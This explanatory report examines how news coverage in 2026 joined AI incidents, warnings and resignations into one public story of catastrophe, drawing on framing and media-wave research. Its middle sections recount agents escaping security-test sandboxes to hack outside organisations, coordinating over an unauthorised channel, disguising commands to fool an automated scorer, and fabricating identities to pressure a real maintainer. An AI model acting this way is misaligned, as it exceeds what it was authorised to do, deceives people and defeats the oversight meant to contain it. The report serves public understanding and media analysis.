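# How Separate AI Incidents Become a Public Story of Catastrophe

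## What is a public narrative of AI catastrophe?

A public narrative of AI catastrophe is a widely shared account that combines separate failures of artificial intelligence (AI), and separate warnings about it, into one story that ends in disaster. In most versions people lose control of the machines, and in the most extreme, humanity dies out. The story can include events as different as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, software giving a defendant a skewed risk score, and a researcher resigning in alarm. Readers come to see each of these as its latest episode. How that happens is a question about newspapers and their readers at least as much as about software, and the run of incidents and warnings that began in July 2026 has made it pressing.

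### Incidents, near misses and warnings

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its operators had authorised. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A warning is a public statement that AI may cause great harm, and it doesn't have to be based on an incident.

Definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. *Name it to tame it*, which explains the definitions of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses "incident" only for events that cause actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or damage to property or the environment. An event that is only potentially harmful is a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public collection open to submissions from anyone, also includes events that nearly caused harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*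 (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions with those in recent laws and finds the same split. Suppose an advanced model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside any test, and nobody is hurt. Under California's SB 53, this is a "critical safety incident" that the developer must report within 15 days if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under the European Union's AI Act, it is not a "serious incident", because no harm has followed.

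Sidhu and colleagues also say it is unresolved when one incident ends and the next begins, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. The number of AI incidents in a given year therefore depends on how they are counted, which gives some freedom to anyone who wants to show a rising series. International aviation rules require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out. AI has no widely adopted system of that kind, so the public tends to hear of an AI near miss, if at all, from the company concerned or from a journalist.

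People join many different kinds of events into one story. These include vehicle accidents, such as the one in 2018 in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and biased decisions by software that scores defendants or job applicants. They also include deepfakes (synthetic images, video or audio that imitate real people) and harms that families attribute to chatbots, among them the suicides of teenagers. More recently, people have added unauthorised acts by agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. In July 2025, an agent from Replit deleted a user's live database after the user had told it to change nothing. The story also includes events that did not involve any action by an AI system. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about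 the dangers. Two months earlier, thousands of people had signed an open letter that asked laboratories to pause their largest experiments.

Anyone who puts deepfakes, agent failures, resignations and letters under one heading has already made a choice, because they differ in kind. A deepfake that defrauds a bank customer works as its maker intended, while the Replit agent did the opposite of what its user wanted. Resignations and letters are testimony, and their value as evidence depends on what the witness knows.

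### Frame, narrative, consolidation

Scholars of communication call the first part of that choice framing. According to the standard account in Entman's *Framing* (1993), a frame is a selective way of presenting an event that can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgment and suggest a remedy. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American foreign news, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned their atheistic aggression and offered American support for the other side as the remedy. A frame can do all this without a false statement. Entman also described an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The safer programme was chosen by 72 per cent of people when they were told that 200 would be saved, and by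 22 per cent when they were told that 400 would die.

A narrative is an account that joins several events in time through characters, causes and an expected ending, whereas a frame can apply to a single event. *Subversive Stories and Hegemonic Tales*, an essay on the sociology of narrative, uses the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea of statements connected by both a temporal and a moral ordering. The moral ordering means that events get better or worse as the story proceeds, and that somebody deserves credit or blame for the change.

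Three other ways of talking about AI risk resemble narratives and often appear alongside them: lists, arguments and forecasts. The entries in a list, such as an incident database, can go in any order, and each is true or false on its own. In an argument, premises support a conclusion: if developers cannot reliably set a system's goals, and the system is more capable than the people around it, then it may do great harm that they cannot prevent. A critic can attack either premise, and it doesn't matter which incident happened first. A forecast gives the probability of an outcome by some date, and anyone can score it after that date. A narrative is harder to check than any of these because much of what it claims lies in the links between episodes, so it can mislead even if every episode is accurate. It may also be true, since some series of accidents do lead to something worse, and calling an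 account a narrative doesn't settle whether it describes one of them.

Consolidation is the process by which separately reported events come to be told and understood as parts of one narrative. The sign of it is that people interpret a new event from the start in light of earlier ones. Telling and understanding can each occur without the other. A newspaper may link five events while its readers still think of them as separate, and readers may connect stories that no journalist connected. Neither alone is consolidation, nor is an increase in the amount of AI news.

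### Three events, told twice

The difference is easiest to see in a small case. The following three events all appear in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016), a study of AI coverage in the *New York Times*.

- Early 1980s: a robot arm kills a factory worker.
- 2014: the entrepreneur Elon Musk calls AI humanity's biggest existential threat.
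- 2016: the news organisation ProPublica reports racial bias in software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again.

Now the same three as a story:

> In the early 1980s, a machine killed a man in a factory. Thirty years later, an investor in the technology warned the public where it was heading, but people carried on as before. Within two years, news broke that machines were helping to decide who went to prison. Their use had spread from factories to courtrooms, and nobody yet knows where it will stop.

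No sentence in the second version is plainly false, except perhaps the last. But it has a protagonist, "machines", which the list lacks. An industrial arm repeats a programmed movement, and a risk score is the output of a statistical formula. They have different designs, makers and purposes. Treating them as one character also commits the teller to a view of what AI is. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, interviewed 57 AI professionals, and found that one of the main disputes in the field is whether AI is a passive tool or something like a mind. A story about machines that advance from place to place needs the second view, because a passive tool can break but can't advance by itself.

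The story also escalates from one man's death to the justice system, though the robot arm did not lead to the court software. The events appear in the order of the headlines, which suggests some causation. Musk's warning comes before the harm and seems to predict it, but the defendants whose scores ProPublica examined had been arrested in 2013 and 2014, and courts had used such scores for years. None of the three events contains the story's ending; the last sentence only points towards it and leaves the reader to fill it in.

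The story also leaves out the people who installed the robot without adequate guards, bought the scoring software, or relied on it in court, while the list at least leaves room for them.

### An older plot

Readers can fill in that ending because it is older than the incidents. Entman wrote that frames are found in the culture, among other places, as a familiar stock that speakers and audiences draw on. That stock includes many stories about machines that escape their makers. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) refers to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The machines in the novel never take control, but Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, cited it when he raised that possibility. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", the robots revolt and kill almost everyone. The *Terminator* films feature Skynet, a military computer network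 that turns on humanity.

Fiction even appears in research that measures hopes and fears about AI. Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016, extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI, and paid online workers to mark the hopes and fears in each. The definition of one fear, loss of control, gave "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios" as examples. *Ex Machina* is a 2014 film about a robot that deceives its way out of confinement. The share of AI articles that expressed this fear more than tripled from the 1980s to the 2010s. Fast and Horvitz also trained a classifier on the newspaper paragraphs, ran it on Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015, and found a similar rise.

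The trend is real but rests on little data. Only 231 mentions of loss of control appeared in thirty years, and a single worker's vote was enough to count one. Optimistic articles also outnumbered pessimistic ones throughout, by two or three to one. The examples Fast and Horvitz quote include a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit their research and a 2015 article about the worries of Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Both articles report warnings, not accidents. This evidence suggests that the fear of losing control spread through the newspaper well before AI agents existed.

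The catastrophe story did not take over the news either. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) coded 208 articles from three leading American dailies between July 2021 and June 2022, just before ChatGPT. They found a cautious press that wrote more about present uses of AI than about speculative futures. The catastrophe story was already available, but journalists mostly did not use it. A study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil that extends to September 2023 found more dramatic coverage. Comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change were common in all three countries, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*.

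By May 2023 the warnings had become blunter. That month the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most advanced systems. The statement named a possible ending but no events leading to it, and it did not by itself turn the incidents of the time into a story. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, went further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a forecast that gives no probability but implies near certainty. Much of the book is argument, but a long section in the middle is a fictional story about an AI named Sable that escapes its developer and eventually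 kills everyone.

Specialists define loss of control, the turning point in this story, narrowly. The definition in the International AI Safety Report of 2026, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts, covers only cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An agent that strays from its task until an engineer shuts it down falls well short of this definition, though in ordinary speech people may well say that the company lost control of it.

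### The rival stories

Catastrophe is only one of the stories people tell about AI. *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI* (Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four narratives about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. The first concerns existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The three events above can fit into any of the four. The retellings in the last column are this report's own illustrations.

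| Narrative | Its claim | The robot arm, the warning and the court software |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Future systems may escape human control, with catastrophe or extinction as the result | Machines gain a hold on human lives, and one man sees early where it leads |
| Effective accelerationist | Fast development will solve global problems; the existential risk is zero or close to it | An accident and a fixable flaw, with a scare in between, on the way to something much better |
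| Real, immediate societal risks | Present harms such as deepfake pornography matter more than speculation, which distracts from them | Employers and courts try out tools on people with little power, while a rich man talks about the distant future |
| Balanced risks | Present and existential risks are connected, and governments should deal with them together | Weak oversight that already hurts workers and defendants would be far more dangerous with stronger systems |

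Musk is a prophet in the first row and a diversion in the third, and the robot arm is a story about technology in one version and about employers in another. The events alone are not enough to choose between these versions, although evidence about them could make some much harder to defend.

The typology sorts what people say, and Gilardi and colleagues did not claim that the four accounts are equally common or that the list is complete. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) uses three groups instead. The balanced account also seems the weakest of the four as a story, whatever its merits as policy, because it has no obvious villain and no ending. The tone of the coverage did change measurably. In 2023 the number of news articles on AI jumped, and 46 per cent of those on generative AI were negative, according to *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary from the Hertie School, the university of one of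 the co-authors.

Stories about a future AI catastrophe need not reduce readers' concern about AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the complaint that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from everything else. The three online experiments had more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, some of whom saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk. The University of Zurich reported that the headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but that participants remained considerably more worried about the harms AI was already doing.

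## How did the AI incidents of 2026 become one public story?

Until the summer of 2026, the story of machines escaping control rested mostly on fiction and warnings. Then, between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had got into other organisations' computers. A researcher also resigned in alarm, which meant newspapers could link the break-ins to a possible catastrophe. The known damage was small, and most of the break-ins began as security tests that went wrong.

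### July and August: the break-ins

On 16 July Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own agents. It had been testing them on hacking exercises in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet, but they got out. They were trying to complete a test, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. From 11 to 13 July they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and took full control of one, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, which summarises OpenAI's later investigation. They also exposed some private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging. OpenAI said that the attack did not affect customers' data or the running of the service.

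Within two days, the press had connected the attack to an older plot from science fiction. A 23 July Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), called it "the kind of development once seen only in science fiction". According to the headline, some people saw the attack as a "warning shot", a phrase that implies a series of incidents with a more harmful one to come.

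OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs, as Sharma reports in *From chatbots to hackers* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained access to the live systems of three unnamed organisations. The models had been doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a hacker must retrieve a hidden piece of data, and their instructions described the targets as simulated. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case.

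Two more cases followed in the first week of August. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network. When its first efforts failed, the model invented identities and used them to press a real person, who maintained a project on the developer platform GitHub, to approve malicious code. Accounts of the test describe attempts but mention no damage. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* described it on 5 August as "the most recent case" of unauthorised actions by AI models. Within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, journalists were presenting a new incident as part of a series.

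Meta disclosed on the same day that one of its models had reached the internet during a security test and hacked another company. It blamed a "misconfiguration" in a test run by an outside firm, Irregular, according to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, a copy of an Associated Press article. Irregular said this was the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. The two incidents therefore had the same cause, but when they are listed by company, the second looks like independent confirmation of the first.

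In August OpenAI suspended the training of its most powerful models for two weeks because of the Hugging Face attack. On 26 August it published its investigation, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published theirs. The investigations found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some agents disguised their commands, but AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* notes that they did so to fool an automated scorer, not people. By then OpenAI itself was calling the attack a "warning shot".

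These reports put the July attack back in the news and made it look bigger. They also quoted the agents, which had greeted their successes with "BOOM!" and "Whoa!", according to the Russian magazine *Profile*'s article *"Потеря контроля" над ИИ* ("Loss of control" over AI, 2026). The article grouped the 700 agents with Anthropic's cases and with an Australian's personal AI assistant that had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to make room for its user. It took its label for all these cases from the Loss of Control Observatory, a project that had counted more than 300 such incidents in July and more than 1,600 since January. The Observatory gathers reports from X users, so its count can rise because AI systems misbehave more often or because people talk about it more, and both could have happened in July.

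### September: the warnings

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 per cent. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the resignation the same day, and Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon on CNN.

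To the summer's break-ins the thread added an ending and a date.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the connection explicit four days later. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He warned that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents, misbehaving as the July agents had, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The forecast's deadline falls in September 2027, although the word "could" will make it hard to score. Readers who took the forecast as a story could see the Hugging Face attack as its beginning.

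More disclosures came in the same days. After Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German wiki, the company acknowledged it. On 11 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also hit RubyGems, a code repository that programmers across the industry rely on. The researchers who found that intrusion said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials. OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign".

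### The articles that joined the events

At the end of that week the *Wall Street Journal* reported that panic about AI had spread across mainstream America, in an article that the Hindustan Times reprinted. It called the week "a tipping point in a backlash that has been building for months". The article linked the Hugging Face attack to the summer's opposition to Flock Safety's surveillance cameras, resistance to data centres and the fear of job losses. The other three have little to do with escaped agents. A camera or a data centre can anger its neighbours even when it works as its owner intends. The *Journal* could join such different events because its story was about the public, which was upset about all of them.

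Futrelle (2026) focused on the agents in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in *The Nation* on 14 September. His article went from Hugging Face through Anthropic, Meta, the German wiki and RubyGems to Coxon's thread. "The AI world has been having something of a cockroach summer," he wrote, explaining that anyone who sees one cockroach probably has an infestation. On this view, every disclosure is evidence of others still hidden, so a reader's alarm should grow faster than the list of incidents. Futrelle also slightly overstated the size of the July attack, writing that all 1,200 agents coordinated it, while METR and Redwood counted about 700.

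He quoted Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, who said the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her judgement was much more alarming than the damage at Hugging Face because she was considering how the agents had organised themselves and what more capable ones might do.

The infestation argument soon gained some support. By late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios report that Parekh (2026) cites in *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*. An episode under examination may turn out to be trivial, so the figure is evidence that much was undisclosed but not that it was dangerous. Parekh, a technology analyst, wrote that the incidents had seemed like "one-off stories" a few months earlier and that now "they feel like a flood".

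Other journalists covered the same events without turning them into a story of catastrophe. In a chronology published on the same day as Futrelle's article, Sharma pointed out that most of the incidents had occurred in deliberately difficult security tests, sometimes with the usual safeguards reduced. On 11 September, Albergotti (2026) had argued in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that people who simply believe the predictions of extinction will miss real risks, such as destabilised economies and societies. In Salon, Troy Farah placed the alarm in a long history of human fantasies about the end of the world and said that nobody knows whether AI will become an agent of mass destruction.

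### How far it spread, and whether July was quiet

Most of the numbers for September come from the *Journal*'s article. Posts by Coxon and a colleague together drew hundreds of millions of views, though X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several. Page views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, to a record. Nate Soares's publisher told him that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, had sold more copies that Wednesday than it usually does in a week. Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit funded mainly by grants, received several individual donations within two days, including one of $40,000.

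The reporters also collected scenes from church groups, family dinners and a school hockey match. In Miami a worship leader told his minister that the subject was "everywhere in the press now, as opposed to being an isolated thing". He was describing consolidation directly, and he attributed it to the press. Reporters who look for worried people will find them, but the same article also mentions an evening with about a dozen chief executives of young technology companies, none of whom took the threat to humanity seriously. It describes the belief that AI will lead to extinction as a fringe opinion among industry experts.

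July was quieter than this, but the press still reacted strongly. By 23 July, an Associated Press story had used the terms "rogue", "science fiction" and "warning shot". In late November, The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* recalled that policymakers had spoken that summer of the Hugging Face agents as if they were characters from *Terminator 2*.

Ordinary readers seem to have responded much less. If Wikipedia's article reached its record readership in September, fewer people were reading it in July. Soares said in September that his message "never broke containment until now". The filmmaker Daniel Roher, whose documentary about AI risk came out in March to a mixed reception, began to get calls from friends and family only in the week of Coxon's thread. Both men had been trying to draw attention to the subject, so they were well placed to notice a change but perhaps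 inclined to overstate it. Audience figures for July would be better evidence. Judging by the available evidence, the break-in was big news in July, but general alarm came seven weeks later, with the resignation.

### Late September: the list

By mid-September the series of incidents had a name and people expected it to develop in a certain direction, so they could easily fit new disclosures into it. Six disclosures made between then and early October appear below, as the Associated Press described them.

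| Disclosed | What happened | Who disclosed it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 September | Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during a security test | Google, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal* | Unauthorised access to three companies |
| 24 September | An OpenAI agent got into a public Australian portal for Medicare statistics in June | Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese | The portal held aggregate data; the government said the agent saw no personal information |
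| 25 September | OpenAI's models used US government websites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's, in unexpected ways | OpenAI | Public information only; OpenAI found no sign of a compromise |
| 25 September | Agents that appeared to come from OpenAI tried to hack the site of the US Education Department's civil rights office | Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI | None; the attempt failed |
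| 28 September | Agents tried to hack the site of Library and Archives Canada in May and June | Transluce, which did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI | None apparent; the government saw no sign of a compromise |
| 9 October | Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July | Anthropic | None; the site marked the tip as spam |

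As the list grew, its entries became less harmful. Two of the six were failed attempts and one was a spam message. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google all came from tests that involved outside contractors. Irregular was the contractor at both Meta and Google, and it ran the tests in which Gemini broke out.

OpenAI's own precautions then became part of the story. The day after the disclosure about US government sites, the company announced a second pause in the training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it held back the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Newspapers listed both decisions among the alarming events. Stopping a risky release can be a sign of danger or of working controls, and readers could not tell which from the list. OpenAI had released newer versions of the model by 19 November.

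On 30 September, the Associated Press published *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), which introduced its entries with the words "In one alarming announcement after another". The headline was sober, and the second paragraph of context gave the critics' view that many of the incidents were mainly due to the companies' poor security. But the full headline dated the developments "since the attack on Hugging Face", which presented that attack as the start of an era. On 1 October, the AJC, an Atlanta newspaper, ran a blunter headline, *Timeline shows troubling cases where AI goes rogue* (2026). A week later, the label had become a permanent category on Hackmageddon, a website that tracks cyberattacks. Its *Rogue AI Agents* (2026) is a live dashboard that updates whenever someone adds an incident.

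The Associated Press kept adding to *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The Philadelphia tip was at the top by 10 October, and two weeks later the newest entry was the case of Mythos 5 and its fake identities. Anthropic had just released the results of an internal review, which found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack once it had begun. The review was new, but CBS had reported the incident on 5 August, so anyone counting the entries would have seen a summer event listed as the news of 23 October.

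### October to early December

The story continued in the autumn and grew to include events less and less connected to the original ones. Meanwhile, the people who had been warning about AI the longest turned on one another.

By early November, the story was already widening. A New York Times essay, which the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 published in translation, compared the alarm over AI with the alarms over climate change and Covid. It noted that the forecasters had been right about progress in programming and mathematics but badly wrong about jobs and economic growth. Yet it too cited a mixed set of events as grounds for concern: the July agents, an AI-built worm that could take over phones through WeChat, and the part AI played in choosing an Iranian primary school as a target. In the school case, people used AI as a tool in a war and made the decision to strike themselves.

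On 3 November an X account named Whale Scan called October "Black October" for banks. Its post grouped together attacks by AI agents on South Korean banks, a fraud with a cloned voice in Italy, a $6 billion theft that the FBI blamed on North Korea, and a manhole that exploded outside the World Bank. It also advised readers to keep some cash at home. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of what a panel of experts fear from AI, reproduced the post in full.

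In November 2026, several major services were disrupted within five days. Microsoft's email and messaging services went down on 12 November. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, and airlines cancelled some 12,000 of them, according to Edwards in *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*. On 16 November customers of JPMorgan Chase and other large banks could not reach their accounts or make payments. That evening the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry blamed "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The contact believed that programs that write and repair their own code were overwhelming older systems that could not keep up.

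In the same interview, Mullin said his own cybersecurity agency had assessed the failures as "all individually unrelated". Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, reports that the FAA blamed a flood of data on its network, Microsoft a bug from July combined with heavy traffic and reduced capacity, and Chase a software bug. None of them blamed AI, and Microsoft explicitly ruled out AI agents. These denials nevertheless appeared under a headline that described bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI". Even if Mullin's contact was right, hurried software changes that overload old equipment differ from agents that escape from a test. The critic Gary Marcus, who shared the contact's intuition, doubted that the companies were being candid and that anyone had fully investigated, which leaves the question open but is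 not evidence of a cause.

By this point, even a denial could add to the story. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his widely read newsletter *AI #195* (19 November), covered the outages under a mocking heading about how this was definitely not a cyberattack. According to PJ Media's *DHS Secretary Mullin's Theory About the Recent Outages Is Kind of Unsettling* (2026), Vice President JD Vance said that many of his friends had asked whether they should build a bunker or store food and water, and he told them no. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that an October survey had already found Americans more afraid of AI than of a loved one falling seriously ill.

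Evidence that bore more directly on the predicted ending received less attention. On 5 November, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping to build AI. The report came out amid news of the midterm elections. Anthropic had also redacted the most important data, so outsiders could not judge how convincing the finding was, as *Mother Jones* explains in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Specialists still noticed it. Paul Christiano, a researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, said there was a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months. *Mother Jones* calls such short timescales an outlier, since most people in the AI safety community expect dangers of that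 size in a few years. The Dutch author Rutger Bregman, who used to think that research on rogue AI was a waste of talent, also became alarmed, and explained why on 11 November in *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026).

By November, even a small incident could become part of the story. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* presented this as part of a series that included the Hugging Face incident, alongside a speech in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. Russell's use of the phrase is much broader than the definition in the International AI Safety Report, since OpenAI did regain control.

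Anthropic had meanwhile become harder to place in the story. It had supplied three of the main elements: a run of incidents, the resigning researcher and the executive who warned. On 19 November it completed the largest stock market flotation on record, raising $81 billion, and protesters gathered support for a demonstration at the company that day. On 30 November Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He said he wanted "a higher standard of safety" and was not reacting to any specific incident, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model*. Ortutay still linked the pressure on the industry to the run of models evading instructions. The AI safety community, once the company's closest ally, was increasingly critical of it, and investors pushed its shares up on news of the delay, as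 Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the world was at a tipping point. He read from a letter by the AISI, which believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham, who had taken office in July, called it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since then, The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. His office's statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), raised the AISI's concern alongside a cyberattack that had hobbled Britain's Department for Work and Pensions the week before. Burnham thought the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not established who they were.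 If he was right, the tools did what the attackers wanted. That is a reason to strengthen cyber defences, but it is little evidence about whether people can keep control of AI. Donald Trump, by contrast, had dismissed the need for international guardrails in September.

By this point, local and foreign newsrooms could attach the whole series of incidents to any AI news. *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, from the San Francisco-area television station KTVU, followed the company's announcement with a list of six entries from July to September. It named ChatGPT as the system that hacked Hugging Face, although the agents ran on an internal prototype and on GPT-5.6 Sol in a test setting. In Nigeria, Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* offered a similar list. In early December, *Are you worried about AI?* (2026), from the Irish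 news site The Journal, invited readers to write in about their worries. The topics it suggested were jobs, exams, cybersecurity, literacy, the ability to think for oneself and the future of humanity.

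## How do newsrooms turn separate events into a wave?

In September 2026 newspapers reported a new AI incident every few days. Agents may have been misbehaving more often than in the spring, or journalists and companies may have begun to look for events that nobody would have reported before. The communication researcher Hans Mathias Kepplinger writes in his preface to *From Media Hype to Twitter Storm* (Vasterman, 2018) that people find it very difficult to tell a growing number of reports from a growing number of incidents. People outside newsrooms count crimes, accidents and earthquakes, so researchers have been able to compare news coverage of these events with the counts.

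### A crime wave from three small stories

From November 1975 to April 1977, the sociologist Mark Fishman observed a New York City television station. During that time, every daily paper and all five local television stations in the city ran stories about a sudden rise in attacks on the elderly. The wave of coverage lasted about seven weeks and reached the national news. In *Crime Waves as Ideology*, first published in 1978, Fishman (1984) compared six months of these reports with police statistics and concluded that it was doubtful whether a crime wave had occurred.

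In Vasterman's account of the study, a television reporter combined three small stories, which would probably never have made the news on their own, under the theme of rising crime against the elderly by offenders from ethnic minorities. Journalists watch each other's output, so other newsrooms picked up the theme and looked for cases that fitted it. Each case made the theme more newsworthy and editors more likely to accept the next one. A city the size of New York has more crime than its newspapers can print, so reporters could keep finding cases for weeks without inventing anything.

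Reporters got their cases from official agencies, which gave officials some control over the wave. Fishman argued that once a theme is in the news, the authorities can add to it, change it or deny it. The journalist Lincoln Steffens had described this process from the inside decades earlier. He and a rival, Jacob Riis, tried to outdo each other with robbery stories, and other reporters joined in until Theodore Roosevelt, then president of the police board, stopped them.

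Police statistics are an imperfect measure of crime because the police produce them. According to *The Impact of a Crime Wave*, an article in the *Law & Society Review*, the police can suppress reported crime fairly easily, though they find it all but impossible to suppress crime itself. Flat figures could therefore hide a real increase. Later cases are consistent with Fishman's, however. Loo's *Creating a Crime Wave*, which compares American polls, news coverage and crime statistics, reports that crime became the nation's "most important problem" in 1994 for the first time in polling history. This followed an unprecedented wave of crime news and came while crime was falling. *Fads in Fear*, by the sociologist Best (2021), notes that the press announced a wave of school shootings in 1998 and 1999, although all the available statistics suggested that such shootings had declined during the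 decade.

Best thinks journalists connect events more readily than they used to. In 1836, New York's newspapers covered the axe murder of a prostitute at great length, but they treated it as a single terrible event. After a school shooting in Quebec in 2006, commentators immediately treated that one crime as an example of a larger problem, blaming violent video games, goth culture and the province's long quarrel over language, among other things.

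### What happens after a key event

To avoid the problem with police figures, Kepplinger and Habermeier in 1995 studied events that happen whether or not anyone reports them, such as an earthquake in California and a major traffic accident. They compared coverage before and after these key events. According to Vasterman's summary, journalists reported similar events much more afterwards, and published more statements from interest groups, more debates and more opinion on the subject. The number of earthquakes or accidents did not explain the increase.

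Newsrooms can turn separate events into a wave because they normally give most events little or no coverage. Devès (2019) examined 320,888 articles that 32 newspapers around the world published in 2015. There were 1,559 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more that year, and three of them received 71 per cent of the earthquake coverage. An editor who becomes interested in earthquakes therefore has more than 1,500 others to choose from and can run a series of stories about them even in an average year.

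Media attention and the number of events can also move in opposite directions for decades. In *Mediatization and the disproportionate attention to negative news*, Van der Meer, Kroon and colleagues followed coverage of aviation incidents from 1991 to 2015. The number of incidents fell over that period, while the relative media attention to them rose.

Hans-Bernd Brosius and Peter Eps, also in 1995, studied which of the many available events journalists pick, using four heavily covered attacks on foreigners in Germany. They compared newspaper content with data from the Federal Criminal Police Office, which had recorded about 15,000 other attacks, molestations and offences. They found that newspapers were more likely to report an offence if it resembled one of the four in its victims, location or type of attack. They called this prototyping, because the key event gives journalists a model and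 they recognise events that match it as news. After a notorious arson attack on a hostel, for instance, a second hostel fire would probably get into the paper ahead of a beating in the street, even if the beating did more harm.

The German violence may well have been increasing at the time, partly through imitation. That would not undermine the result, which is about how likely an event was to be reported, not how many events there were. But it would have made it harder for the public to judge what was happening, because newspaper readers saw a selection of offences that looked more alike than the full 15,000 did.

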